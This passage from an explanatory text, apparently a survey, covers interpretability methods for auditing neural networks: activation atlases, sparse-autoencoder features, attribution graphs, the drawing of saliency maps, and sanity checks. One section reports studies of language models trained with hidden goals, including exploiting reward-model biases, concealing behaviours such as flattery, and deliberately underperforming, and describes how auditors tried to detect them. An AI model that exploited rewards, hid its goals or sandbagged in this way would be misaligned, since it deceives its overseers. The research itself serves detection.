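Auditors can't study each channel this way, because a network has thousands of them. The Activation Atlas instead shows a whole layer on one page. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made atlases of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They ran a million photographs through it and, for each photograph, recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position. A layer with 512 channels gives 512 numbers per photograph.

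An algorithm called UMAP then projected the lists to two dimensions, placing similar lists close together on the page. Carter and colleagues drew a grid over the page, averaged the lists in each cell and made an optimised image for each average. They labelled each cell with the class that its activations most supported. In the atlas of a middle layer, one corner has animal heads, with fur, legs, bare ground and water further down.

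The projection keeps some neighbours together, but it can't preserve all the distances. If four lists of 512 numbers are all equally far from each other, no four dots on a page can match those distances. So a wide gap on the page doesn't mean that the network treats two things as very different. Carter and colleagues traced a smooth path on the page from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but they caution that they don't know how it runs through the original activations. Different settings can also change the layout, and atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, so an auditor couldn't lay the atlases of an X-ray classifier before and after retraining side by side to see what changed.

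Averaging within a cell can hide features or create false ones. If half the lists in a cell are (10, 0) and the other half are (0, 10), the average is (5, 5), and the optimised image may show a mixture that no photograph produced. A rare cue barely changes the average of a crowded cell, so the image may not show it.

The atlas might not include a hospital marker. If the marker occupies one of 49 positions, sampling one random position per X-ray will select it only about 2% of the time. Carter and colleagues also excluded positions at the edge of the image, where the markers usually are. An auditor would have to include the edges and sample more positions.

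The atlas did help its makers find faults in InceptionV1. When they compared the activations for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one optimised image on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching as for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to great white shark. They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the label changed to the intended class about 40% of the time. They had picked comparisons that looked promising, and they note that many others don't yield a working patch.

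### Sparse autoencoders and feature pages

Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large set:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here a is the list of the layer's activations at one token (a word or piece of a word), b is a constant list, dᵢ is one of the patterns, and zᵢ is its strength there. Training penalises both the difference between the two sides and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the zᵢ are zero at any token. Researchers call each pattern a feature and zᵢ its activation.

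A feature page, or dashboard, summarises one feature. It usually shows short pieces of text that strongly activate the feature, with the tokens shaded by activation, and often a name written by another language model. The pages in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's language models, also show text that activates the feature less strongly and list the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses.

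A feature page with examples from several activation levels covers weak activations better than a top ten does, but it omits similar texts in which the feature stays inactive. It also cuts off the text around each example, and its list of output tokens leaves out effects that pass through other features. The shading marks where the feature was active, but attention may have brought the information there from earlier tokens. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active on the line break before the line that ended in that word.

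In arithmetic, researchers can check a feature's label against every problem of a certain kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on text examples alone. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58, so the feature should be inactive on that problem. Ameisen and colleagues expect more mistakes in less tidy areas, such as the many kinds of refusal.

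A concept can also be split across many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. If a feature labelled "deception" is inactive, the model may still be representing deception through another feature. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats automatically generated feature names as hypotheses and tests them on new examples, on altered prompts and by changing the features inside the model.

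### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt led to the model's next token. A transformer language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process it at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few features at a time from a large set. But it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, and each feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of several later layers.

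In an 18-layer test model, the substitute with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt, the software therefore adds back the difference between every MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. It also copies the attention weights from the original model and keeps them fixed. The corrected substitute then matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

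The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the added differences and the most likely outputs. The connection from a source s to a target t is:

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

With the attention weights fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. In Lindsey and colleagues' example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 3 and a third feature contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

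The real graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test the path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each edge's weight and rescales the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. To measure a node's influence, it multiplies the weights along each path from the node to the output and adds up the results. If a token supplies 0.5 of a feature's input and that feature supplies 0.4 of the output's input, that path counts for 0.2. The software keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence.

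Ameisen and colleagues report the completeness of the pruned graph for one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

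The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group related features by hand and draw only the parts they find most interesting. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

### What the graph omits

The added differences appear as **error nodes**, which represent the part of the MLP layers' output that the transcoder failed to predict. They have edges going out but none coming in, so an auditor who traces a path back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, that the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

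Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When the model was asked what year the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention weights to these graphs.

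Inactive features don't appear in these pictures either, though a feature's inactivity can determine the model's output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer. They are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, an auditor would need to know what had switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

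Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. The estimate is informal and comes from the people who developed the method, so other auditors might do worse. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and an online viewer that let other auditors try the method on openly available models.

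### Audits of language models

Lindsey and colleagues applied the graphs to a model with a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One bias favoured adding chocolate to recipes, and another favoured ending a poem with an extra rhyme about the task. Features related to these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. When the researchers suppressed these features, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%.

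In the graph for the chocolate bias, these features had only a weak influence, and most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features. Such detail would be hard to get from the model's answers alone. But the researchers knew the biases beforehand, so the case doesn't show that an auditor could have discovered them this way. They warn that their method could well miss safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

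Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, directly tested whether hidden behaviours can be discovered. They gave versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They combined two ways of training in each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, either through chat alone or with an extra tool as well. It made 16 attempts per model and tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

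With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three requires access to the audited model's internals.

The sparse-autoencoder tool gave little benefit on any type of model. It ran 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token and kept the positions where the features shared a theme. Other tools that use a model's activations helped on some models. The five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing.

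Sheshadri and colleagues found that even a tool that uncovers the right evidence may not help the agent. The agent may use the tool too little, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The sparse-autoencoder tool may also have been limited because general prompts might not activate the features for a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. The result is evidence against giving an agent lists of features in this form. A person, or a stronger agent that could choose its own prompts, might learn more from them.

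*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blinded game in which auditors tried to detect models that deliberately did badly on tests. The researchers later examined the sparse-autoencoder features of two such models and were divided on how much these would have helped the auditors. One feature related to refusing requests was unusually active during tests but not among the top 20 on ordinary prompts. The researchers also thought auditors using such features might have wrongly flagged a model that was not doing badly on purpose.

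## Drawing the map: scaling, colour and smoothing

Suppose an auditor has occlusion scores for the pneumonia classifier on a 7 by 7 grid, and all 49 are correct. The default settings of the software that turns them into a picture can still make a trivial effect look strong, or put a neat bright spot where nobody measured anything.

### Scaling and clipping

Colour scales usually run from 0 to 1, so most software first rescales the scores to that range, often by dividing each image's scores by the largest score in that image. If hiding the marker lowers the pneumonia logit by 2.0 points on the first X-ray and by 0.02 on the second, and no other patch has a larger effect on either, the marker gets a score of 1 on both maps.

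| Patch | Score in logits | Colour after scaling each image | Colour on one scale from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First X-ray, marker | 2.0 | 1.00 (full red) | 1.00 (full red) |
| First X-ray, lung | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second X-ray, marker | 0.02 | 1.00 (full red) | 0.01 (almost no colour) |
| Second X-ray, lung | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.0025 (almost no colour) |

With per-image scaling, a map looks the same whether a marker adds 2.0 or 0.02 to the log-odds of pneumonia. If the probability of pneumonia is 50% without the marker, adding 2.0 raises it to 88%, while adding 0.02 raises it to 50.5%.

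The same scaling can mislead a reviewer who compares a model before and after retraining. If retraining removes the marker's effect on the first X-ray and leaves the lung's score at 0.5, the lung goes from a quarter of the scale to full red. The reviewer may conclude that the network now relies more on the lung, although the lung's effect hasn't changed. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by dividing all its SHAP scores by 0.405, the largest in its data, so that each colour meant the same score in every sentence.

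Many programs also clip the scores, because a few extreme pixels can make the rest of the map invisible. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a typical procedure that sets all scores below the 80th percentile to one minimum value and all scores above the 99th to one maximum value, then rescales the map. On a 224 by 224 map, this gives about 40,000 pixels the lowest colour and about 500 the highest.

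Suppose the marker covers 100 pixels with a score of 0.005 each, part of a lung covers 1,000 pixels with 0.001 each, and the other 49,076 pixels have 0.00005 each. The 99th percentile falls among the lung pixels, so clipping there gives the marker and the lung the same full colour, although a marker pixel scores five times as much. The other pixels look unused, but their scores add up to 2.45, compared with 0.5 for the marker and 1.0 for the lung. A network that relied on the contrast of the whole image might produce scores like these, and the clipped map would hide that reliance.

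Signed scores need a scale centred on zero. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, the documentation of a program for drawing attributions, describes two options for scores that run from −0.5 to 1.0. The first stretches that range over the whole colour scale, which puts zero a third of the way up. On a scale from blue through white to red, a patch with no effect would be pale blue, as if it were evidence against pneumonia. A patch that adds 0.25 points would be white. The second runs from −1.0 to 1.0, so white means zero. The documentation recommends it for most attribution methods.

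### Interpolation and smoothing

Each score on a 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the X-ray. Software usually interpolates between the scores, filling in the pixels between the centres of the squares with intermediate values, instead of drawing flat squares. If one square scores 2.0 and its neighbour scores 0, linear interpolation gives 1.5 a quarter of the way between their centres and 1.0 halfway. The result contains no more information than the 49 scores, although it looks like a detailed measurement.

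The peak of an isolated bright spot falls at the centre of its square, wherever in the square the cause is. A marker 10 pixels wide in the corner of a square would be 11 pixels from the peak both horizontally and vertically. A reviewer might look at the peak, find ordinary tissue and dismiss the map.

Bicubic interpolation, which gives smoother curves, can produce scores outside the original range. Suppose the marker lies across two neighbouring squares that score 2.0 each, and the squares around them score 0. A common bicubic formula gives 2.25 on the border between the two. Halfway between the next two squares along the row, which both score 0, it gives −0.125, which a signed colour scale would show as evidence against pneumonia.

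In *Cross-modal triage network*, Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) drew attention maps for a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They used bicubic interpolation to enlarge an 8 by 8 grid to 256 by 256 pixels, which turned 64 numbers into 65,536. A radiologist then graded the maps, giving the top grade when the bright spot was centred precisely on the disease. The grid is too coarse to locate a small finding that precisely, because each number covers a square 32 pixels wide.

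Maps that score every pixel separately can look like scattered dots, so people often blur them. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours turns an isolated pixel with a score of 0.9 into nine pixels with scores of 0.1. This makes thin features, such as a wire or the edge of a letter, fade while broad areas keep their colour.

### Colours and overlays

Blue can mean two things in these maps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a convention in which red features raise the output and blue ones suppress it. On the rainbow scale called Jet, blue means a low score. A marker shown in blue could therefore be evidence against pneumonia or have no effect.

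Jet also gets lighter from dark blue to the cyan and yellow in the middle, then darker again towards deep red, so the highest and lowest scores both look dark in a black-and-white printout. A scale that gets steadily lighter or darker avoids this.

A tutorial from ORNL combines the map with the input in a common way, drawing a Jet heatmap over the image at half opacity, with the plain image beside it. Each pixel is then an average of the X-ray and the colour, which halves the contrast of the X-ray. If a hazy patch has a brightness of 0.6 and the lung around it 0.5, the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, and the changing colours make it even harder to see. The plain image is therefore essential. The tutorial's code also adds a colour bar, but it converts the scores to colours first, so the numbers on the bar don't represent the scores.

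### How drawing changes people's judgement of a map

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how drawing style affects whether people think a map matches an object. They used Grad-CAM maps of photographs and chose ones that matched the object imperfectly. The 90 participants were 49 people recruited online and 41 college students. One group of 30 saw masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold, another saw five contour lines, and the third saw heatmaps.

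In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map, which differed in the threshold of the mask, the level of the lowest contour, or the scores at which the heatmap's colours began and ended. Participants selected every version that captured the outlined object, or selected none. A good version had to cover most of the object, stay mostly within it and include its most characteristic parts.

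The style alone made no significant difference, but it affected how many more maps people accepted when the match was better. Zhao and colleagues measured the match as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the area they cover together. When this rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour versions, 0.80 more heatmaps and only 0.44 more masks. Participants seemed to discount the dimmer parts of a heatmap, which isn't possible with a mask.

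People also accepted more versions when the map spilled over the object (3.59 of nine on average) than when it missed part of it (2.41). For maps that spilled over, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. In an audit, a reviewer may wrongly accept a smooth blob that covers part of a lung and a nearby marker as a map of the lung.

For heatmaps, the lower limit of the colour range had the most influence. With masks and contours, people preferred a higher cutoff when the map extended beyond the object and a lower one when the map missed part of the object. So anyone who adjusts the cutoff for each image can make poor matches look better, even unintentionally. Contours took more mental effort than heatmaps, scoring 5.6 against 4.97 on a workload questionnaire.

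The participants had little or no known background in AI. Their task was to compare the map with an object, so they judged how plausible the map looked. The experiment therefore can't show which style helps people understand a network.

The effect of reducing a map to a mask also depends on the attribution method and the image. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked people to classify photographs from the highlighted segments alone. Grad-CAM segments were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. The pattern was reversed for XRAI, another attribution method.

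### Shaded words

When a saliency map shades text, a long word has a larger shaded area than a short one with the same score. If "gay" and "pathetic" have equal scores in a map for a moderation filter, "pathetic" has more than twice the shaded area, and a moderator may conclude that the filter reacted mainly to the insult.

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that word length affects how people read saliency shading on text. The researchers showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, shaded according to random scores so that the effect of the colour could be separated from the effect of the word. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model.

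Colour had by far the strongest effect, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Ratings were lower for words in longer sentences and drifted upwards over the 150 sentences. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own opinion of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to notice when a map highlights a token that seems unimportant.

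Two more studies confirmed the effect of word length, one with 25 German speakers and the other with 60 participants and integrated-gradients scores. Most of the other effects appeared in only one or two of the three studies.

The third study also tested two remedies. One used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words' colours paler or stronger. This removed the drift over time but replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as distorting. The other drew a bar for each word in a separate area, with fixed marks for 0 and 1. This eliminated the word-length bias, but most of the other distortions remained.

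Bars are the better choice for an audit, and this result is only one reason. When software adjusts colours to suit the reader, two words with the same score can have different colours, so readers can no longer use a colour key to look up a word's score.

The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Wikipedia sentences, analysing responses from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores, and again found an effect of word length. With random scores, people rated a moderately shaded word as more important when it formed a phrase with a strongly shaded word to its left, as "York" does with "New". An unrelated neighbour with darker shading made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the word to the right within a phrase had the clearer influence, and it could raise or lower the rating.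 The direction is therefore hard to predict, and the researchers present their study only as proof that such effects exist.

### Turning a map into sentences

Software can also describe the scores in words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary heatmaps with two ways of doing this. The first finds words and short spans with high scores and inserts them into fixed sentence templates. The second gives GPT-3.5 the text with a score after each word, rounded to two decimals, and asks it for an explanation.

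Ten people with a background in computational linguistics used the explanations to predict the label a BERT classifier had given each text. The texts were 80 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 120 news items on four topics. Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how easy it was to understand.

| Texts and measure | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct predictions | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
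| Film reviews the classifier got wrong: correct predictions | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct predictions | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News the classifier got wrong: correct predictions | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found the GPT-3.5 explanations easiest to understand on both film reviews and news, but these explanations helped them predict the classifier's label better only on film reviews. Feldhus and colleagues describe both the GPT-3.5 and the template explanations as generally easier to understand than heatmaps, though the templates scored slightly lower than heatmaps on news. Participants always saw the text and could often guess the label from it. The study had no group that saw only the text, so it can't show how much any of the explanations helped.

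The GPT-3.5 explanations were less accurate about the scores. One described "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. Another changed "good premise" to "bad premise". GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the film-review explanations, partly because it confused them with negative sentiment. It also added associations of its own, which can make an explanation convincing even though they don't reflect anything the classifier computed.

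These tests used a version from March 2023. Newer language models may copy scores more reliably, but an auditor would still have to check every word and number against the original scores. Templates are safer because they use only words the search has selected, though they leave out the rest. Participants rated numerical scores below 3 out of 5 for usefulness in explanations, but an auditor needs them to compare effects.

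### A colour change in the middle of a study

In the triage study by Ghulam and colleagues, the radiologist judged 54.3% of 116 heatmaps clinically acceptable. After feedback about readability, the researchers redrew 12 cases in high-contrast Jet colours for another evaluation, in which 33.3% were acceptable. They concluded that better contrast did not fix the model's underlying problem with locating disease.

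The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The paper doesn't report the original grades of those 12 cases, which the researchers selected rather than drew at random. The cases may have been harder than average, or the new colours may have made errors easier to see. A third of 12 is only four cases, and one radiologist, a co-author, did all the grading. To isolate the effect of colour, the researchers could have shown the same maps in both colour scales, in random order and several weeks apart.

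### Drawing rules for an audit

**An audit should use one scale for every map**, set before the auditor looks at individual cases. One extreme score could make everything else look pale, so the auditor might cap the scale at 1 logit and print the peak score on each map that goes higher. A second map on its own scale can help reveal faint patterns, but its label should say that its colours aren't comparable with those on the other maps.

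**Each map should have a colour bar in the units of the output**, with zero marked. If the marker's occlusion score is 0.8 logits, the reviewer can compare that with the drop in the output when someone edits the marker out. A bar that runs from "low" to "high" doesn't allow this. For a plain gradient, the bar should be labelled in logits per unit of brightness.

**A map should show the raw grid as flat squares.** The reviewer can then see that a score belongs to a whole square and won't attribute it to whatever lies under a smooth peak. If a report needs a smoothed version, the raw grid should appear next to it.

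**The unmarked input should appear beside the map**, at the same size, so the reviewer can see whether a bright square contains a marker, a wire or diseased tissue. A thin outline on the plain X-ray can show where to look. For text, the equivalent is the unshaded passage with a bar and a number for each word.

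## Testing a map against the model

Even a carefully drawn map of the pneumonia classifier may have little to do with how the classifier works. Completeness and linearity don't guarantee otherwise, as the impossibility theorem showed, so auditors test maps by experiment. They randomise the network's weights, delete what the map highlights, compare the map with a region people have marked, or train a network on a cue they planted. A map can pass any of these tests for reasons unrelated to the audited model.

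### Randomising the weights

If a map shows what a network has learned, erasing the learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this. The software computes a map, then replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output layer back to the input, until none are left. After each layer, it computes a new map and measures how similar it is to the original, for example by rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels when sorted by score (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

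On photographs, randomizing every weight in the network changed the maps from the plain gradient but barely changed those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. On a chest X-ray, such a map would outline the ribs, the heart and the hospital marker whether or not the classifier used any of them.

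Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks had learned nothing general about handwritten digits, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signed scores, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, it stayed well above zero, and the outline of a bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. So an auditor who tests signed scores but shows reviewers absolute ones hasn't tested the map the reviewers see. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, its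 maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation did.

A method that fails this test can't help anyone find faults in a particular network. A pass shows at most that the map depends on the weights, and a low similarity score doesn't prove even that. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that pure noise does extremely well on the test. Two independently generated noise maps are uncorrelated, so they look like a perfect response to randomisation. The gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage over smoother ones.

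Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place for most of the test. Suppose the last trained layer has an activation of 10 at the marker and 1 at a patch of lung, and each feeds the next layer through a random weight drawn from the same normal distribution. The marker's contribution will be larger in magnitude about 94% of the time, so a faithful map should often stay bright there. The effect is stronger in networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

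They also found that the randomisation test disagrees with another common test. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient and integrated gradients under randomisation, but clearly better when they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph and measured the fall in the network's output. The two results may be compatible. Most image networks use edges, so blurring the edges lowers the output of almost any of them, and a map of edges can do well on the blurring test without being specific to the network under test.

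Whether a method passes the randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes on images built so that one of two objects decides the label. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the result also depends on how the software draws the random weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but that the amount of change shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

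*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the model's layers from the input upwards. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse, as expected if noise had helped them. The largest gap between methods in structural similarity (SSIM) shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

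Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result is:

(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

If randomising the whole network raises the entropy from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. Noise has the same entropy both times and gets 0, so it no longer scores best. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. Shuffling the pixels of both maps wouldn't change the result, so an auditor can't use the test to check whether the marker is bright for the right reason. Across ten attribution methods and four pairings of network and dataset, no method was consistently best.

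The original test is still in use, and people sometimes conclude more from it than it can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low similarity after top-down randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would also produce a low similarity.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test checks whether the highlighted parts of an image affect the trained network's output. The software removes parts of the image in order of their score, highest first, and records the output after each removal. Suppose the pneumonia logit is 4.0 on the full X-ray. Removing the top 10%, 20% and 30% of patches lowers it to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, while removing the same shares in random order lowers it to 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8. The average drop is 3.0 for the map and 0.8 for the random order, so the map has an advantage of 2.2. Researchers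 call the average drop AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, which should make the output rise quickly if the map is good.

An accurate map can fail one of these tests and pass the other. If the marker and the lung haze are each enough to produce a logit of 4, and the map ranks the marker highest, deleting the marker leaves the logit at 4 because the haze is still there. Inserting only the marker into an empty image also raises the logit to 4. Auditors should therefore run both tests and treat different results as a hint that the network can reach its answer in more than one way.

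A larger problem is that an X-ray with a third of its patches missing looks like nothing in the training data. The output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, regardless of which patches were removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, and the first network failed because it had never seen such images.

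### Retraining, or filling the gap better

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a test called ROAR, for Remove and Retrain. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with several different shares of the pixels replaced, training five networks for each. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the map is at identifying informative pixels.

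An experiment on a small artificial dataset shows the error that retraining corrects. Each example had 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. The researchers removed features by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would have with a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

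On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

These results measure how well a map finds information in a collection of images. An auditor wants to know about one particular network, which ROAR replaces with a new one. Suppose the audited classifier relies on the hospital marker and its map correctly highlights it. A network retrained on X-rays without markers can still recognise the hospital from the style of the image, as Zech and colleagues' network did. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change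 of network and the problem of redundant information, and suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of damage, so that a sudden fall shows when the last copy of the information has gone.

The filled pixels can also reveal the label. If a method covers the lungs in X-rays with pneumonia and the marker in the others, the retrained network can learn to predict the label from the shape of the grey patch.

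ROAD (Remove and Debias) avoids retraining by making the edits to an image harder to detect. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) uses it to audit networks that classify lesions on mammograms. The software replaces between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, first starting with the highest-scoring pixels and then, in a separate run, with the lowest-scoring. It then subtracts the second drop from the first. If the drops are 1.2 and 0.9, the map's gain is 0.3, and much of the 1.2 probably came from the editing itself.

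The gain was above zero in 94% to 99% of the mammograms. That is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because it compares a map only with its own reverse. A map that marks anything conspicuous, made without using the network, might pass too. Interpolation also works better on small cues. It can remove a thin letter cleanly, but it replaces half a lung with a smooth area that no patient has.

### Localisation scores and what chance would give

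Two common localisation scores are the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest point falls on the marked region, and the share of the map's total value that falls inside that region. Both depend on the region's size. If a lesion covers 30% of the picture, a peak placed at random will hit it 30% of the time. Marked regions also tend to lie in similar places across pictures, so a map that always highlights the middle can score much better than one with a random peak.

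Jaheen corrects the share of the score for size by comparing the lesion with the rest of the breast:

lift = log₂ [ (E / lesion area) ÷ ((1 − E) / area of the rest) ]

E is the lesion's share of all positive scores. The median lesion covers about 1.3% of the breast. If E is 5% for a lesion of that size, the lesion gets 5 / 1.3 = 3.85 per unit of area, and the rest of the breast gets 95 / 98.7 = 0.96. The ratio is 4.0, so the lift is log₂ 4, or about 2 bits. Each additional bit doubles the ratio, and a map with the same score everywhere gets 0. If the lesion covered 10% of the breast, the same 5% share would give −1.1 bits, which is worse than a uniform map.

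The formula gives minus infinity when the lesion receives none of the map's score, so Jaheen first mixes 1% of a uniform map into the scores. This lowers the 2.00 bits in the example to 1.99 and makes the lowest possible lift about −6.7. Small lesions can still reach higher values than large ones, so lesions of different sizes aren't fully comparable.

A localisation score measures plausibility, even when corrected for chance. It tests faithfulness only if the auditor already knows what the network uses.

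### Planting a cue

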